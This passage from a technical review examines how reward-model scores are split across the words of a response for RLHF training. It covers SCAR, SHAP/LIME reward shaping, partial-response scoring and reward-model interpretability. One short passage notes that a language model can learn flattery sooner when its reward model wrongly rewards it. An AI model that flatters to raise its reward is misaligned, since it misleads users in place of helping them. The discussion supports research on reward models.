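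Setting the empty coalition's score to zero makes the values add up to the response's full score, which is convenient for training. It is a poor choice for explanation because it gives every unit an equal share of the score the reward model would give the empty response. In the egg example, each sentence's value falls by 0.75. "Great question!" goes from 0.65 to −0.10, although adding it raises the score whether or not the answer is present.

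Cao and colleagues tested the method on writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 small, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and following instructions with a 7-billion-parameter model. For the film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The table gives the average reward on test prompts after training, over five runs:

| Task | One reward at the end | Reward split evenly | SCAR |
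|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Language models used as judges preferred SCAR's output to that of the model trained with one reward at the end in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions, so the higher rewards came with some improvement by another standard. The reported spread between runs is 0.00 for several averages, which is surprisingly small for reinforcement learning.

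The choice of units has a large effect on training compute. In one run with each unit for summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the two runs reached similar rewards.

### Learning how to spread the reward

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, score every token with SHAP or LIME, using the reward model's score for partly masked text as the value function. They treat the results as noisy and learn how much weight to put on them. A softmax first turns the token scores into positive shares $s_t$ that add up to one. With one attribution method, the reward at token $t$ is

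$$R_t = w_1\, s_t\, r(x, y) + w_2\, r(x, y)\,[t = T], \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

When several attribution methods are used, each has its own weight. Bayesian optimization chooses the weights over 25 trials. Each trial briefly trains the language model on about 80 examples with one set of weights, then measures the reward on separate prompts. A statistical model uses the results to predict which untested weights will work well. Full training then uses the best weights from the trials.

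The softmax discards the signs of the attributions. Suppose three tokens have SHAP values of 1, 0 and −1, so that their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the response's reward is 2, the tokens get 1.33, 0.49 and 0.18, which preserves their order. But if the reward is −2, they get −1.33, −0.49 and −0.18, so the token that raised the score most gets the largest penalty.

Koo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness data and a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a set of rated responses. They compared their method with *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which splits the reward according to the reward model's attention weights. The win rates are against the language model before reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge:

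| How the reward is spread | Reward, helpfulness | Win rate (%), helpfulness | Reward, UltraFeedback | Win rate (%), UltraFeedback |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| One reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |
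| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 |

With fixed weights, neither SHAP nor LIME raised the average reward on helpfulness, although both raised the win rate. Combining the two with learned weights did best in all four columns shown. Adding attention made the results worse, even though the search could have given it a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too few trials. If so, the differences between the rows partly reflect how well the search went.

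### Owen values and Shapley values again

Koo and colleagues compute Owen values in practice and write that these provably produce the same solution as Shapley values. Their own example shows otherwise. An invented reward model scores every partly masked version of "I like apples": 0 with no words, 0.3 for "I", 0.5 for "like", 1.2 for "apples", 0.9 for "I like", 1.3 for "I" and "apples", 1.7 for "like apples" and 2.1 for the whole sentence. These scores give:

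| | "I" | "like" | "apples" |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Shapley values | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 |
| Owen values, "I like" / "apples" | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.200 |
| Owen values, "I" / "like apples" | 0.350 | 0.600 | 1.150 |

All three rows add up to 2.1. They differ because the three words have a joint interaction of 0.2, which the Owen values divide according to the grouping. The gaps are small here and may not matter much for training. But SCAR also relies on Owen values, so neither paper's results are strictly results for Shapley values.

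### What better training shows

Both papers argue that spreading the reward leaves the best possible language model unchanged. The argument needs only that the pieces add up to the original reward. SCAR's pieces do so by the efficiency property, and Koo and colleagues' do because the shares and the weights each add up to one. (Their published proof takes a different route and treats the sum of the attributions so far as a function of the text so far. This doesn't hold, since a token's SHAP value also depends on the words after it.)

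An even split and the attention split meet the same condition, as would a rule that gave all of response A's 3.1 points to "Great question!" and none to the answer. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the pieces describe what the reward model relies on.

Learning speed is better evidence because the split can affect it. Part of the gain may come from giving rewards earlier, and SCAR's experiments test for this with an even split. The even split beat the single reward on film reviews and slightly on summaries, but did worse on instructions. SCAR did better than the even split on all three tasks, which suggests that where the reward goes matters.

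A stricter control would shuffle SCAR's values among the units of each response. The total, sizes and timing of the rewards would stay the same, and only which unit gets which value would change. If the model trained equally well on shuffled values, the gain could not be credited to the attribution. Neither paper reports this control, and Koo and colleagues do not include an even split either.

Even if an attribution clearly outperformed shuffled values as a training signal, it might still be inaccurate. The best model in Koo and colleagues' comparison learned from shares without signs, so a distorted attribution can still be useful for training. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) likewise converts its scores into weights. It applies occlusion to reward models that score individual steps of a response, replacing each removed token with a padding token.

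Successful training can also hide a bad reward model. If the reward model wrongly rewards flattery, an accurate attribution will assign more reward to the flattery, and the language model may learn flattery sooner.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests credit assignment more directly, on a constructed problem that separates rewards earned by skill from rewards due to luck. None of the prominent existing methods it examined assigned fully correct credit. The test covers actions in reinforcement learning rather than the words of a response, but its design would also suit reward models.

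### Responses with missing parts

Both methods rely on the reward model's scores for incomplete responses, but most reward models are trained only to compare complete ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give arbitrary scores to the beginnings of responses, such as "Boil it for", because the training does not determine what those scores should be.

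The proof shows what is possible, but trained models may behave better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared the scores of partial and complete responses to 50 prompts. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Some of this rise is automatic, because a longer beginning shares more text with the full response. A beginning such as "Boil it for" is also much closer to normal text than most coalitions, which have gaps throughout. It could still become a good answer, whereas "Boil for minutes" already looks like a bad one.

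It is also unclear what the score of an incomplete response should mean. SCAR uses the score of the fragment as it stands. Cao and colleagues say that the average score over completions written by the language model would be ideal. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the score of the best completion. For "Boil it for", these scores could be very low, moderate and high, respectively. Scoring the fragment as it stands penalises every gap for making the response incoherent, so words can get credit just for completing a sentence. Averaging over completions gives little credit to a word that the model would have written anyway, as does filling gaps in a message with a language model.

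Developers can also train the reward model on partial responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) does this to make the model's scores for partial and complete responses consistent. An attribution then explains the retrained model, which may have different faults from the original.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes scores for partial responses are meaningful. For example, they say this assumption may fail in mathematical reasoning because some reward systems check only the final answer.

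### Tests against known preferences

There appears to be no published test of whether word attributions for a reward model reveal a known preference, such as one for long or heavily formatted responses. The closest work tests other kinds of explanation.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model prefers one response. It then checks whether adding the described property and removing it each change the reward in the expected direction. For one reward model, the trained model's explanations passed both checks 48.44% of the time, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o's.

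*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a property such as sentiment or complexity affects the reward. A language model rewrites a response to change the property, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite with the original, helps cancel out the side effects of rewriting. The measured effect could serve as the reference answer for a test of attributions.

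A reward model's preference for longer responses would be hard to detect in any list of word scores. If the model adds 0.02 points per token, a 300-token response gains 6 points from its length. Occlusion that deletes tokens would add only 0.02 to each token's score for length, which a reader would probably overlook. If occlusion replaces tokens with placeholders instead, the length stays the same, so the attribution doesn't show the preference at all.

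Formatting should be easier, because its marks appear at specific places in the text. A developer could train a reward model to add one point to the score of any response with bullets and then check whether the attribution method assigns that increase to the bullets, much as Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in a classifier's training data. Using pairs of responses that differ only in their bullets would make the test stricter, since the bullets must account for the whole difference in score.

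### Reading the reward model's internals

People with access to the reward model's weights can also analyze its internal states. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. From its 16,384 features, they selected 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety.

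They then used these features to find the training pairs that most strongly taught safe behaviour, reversed the labels of those pairs and trained new reward models. These are the scores of the smaller model on a standard benchmark after reversing 5% of the labels:

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety | General chat |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
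| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By SAFER's features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Shi and colleagues could identify pairs that matter for safety but not for chat by using the features, but not by using the difference in reward. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores also raised the model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. Both experiments test what a model learns from the training data. They do not show that the original reward model relied on a particular feature for a particular response, because Shi and colleagues did not change the features and measure the effect on the reward.

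*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that makes this kind of comparison for a reward model's components. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state. Each layer adds something to that state, so the score divides exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf compared the sizes of these contributions with the effect of patching, which replaces a component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one.

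Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of patching it was −0.26 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model and −0.03 for another. For one response pair, the last layers had the largest contributions, but patching the first layer had by far the largest effect. So although the contributions add up exactly to the score, they did not reliably predict what happens when a component changes. Shapley values for words can have the same problem.

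The result comes from only three response pairs per model. Patching the first layer replaces information about nearly every word of the response, so a large effect there is unsurprising. The software also includes direct tests for length and formatting preferences, but Nadaf ran them on only three pairs for length and two for formatting, and warns that such small samples are unreliable. In the formatting test, one reward model gave the formatted versions higher scores and the other gave them lower scores.
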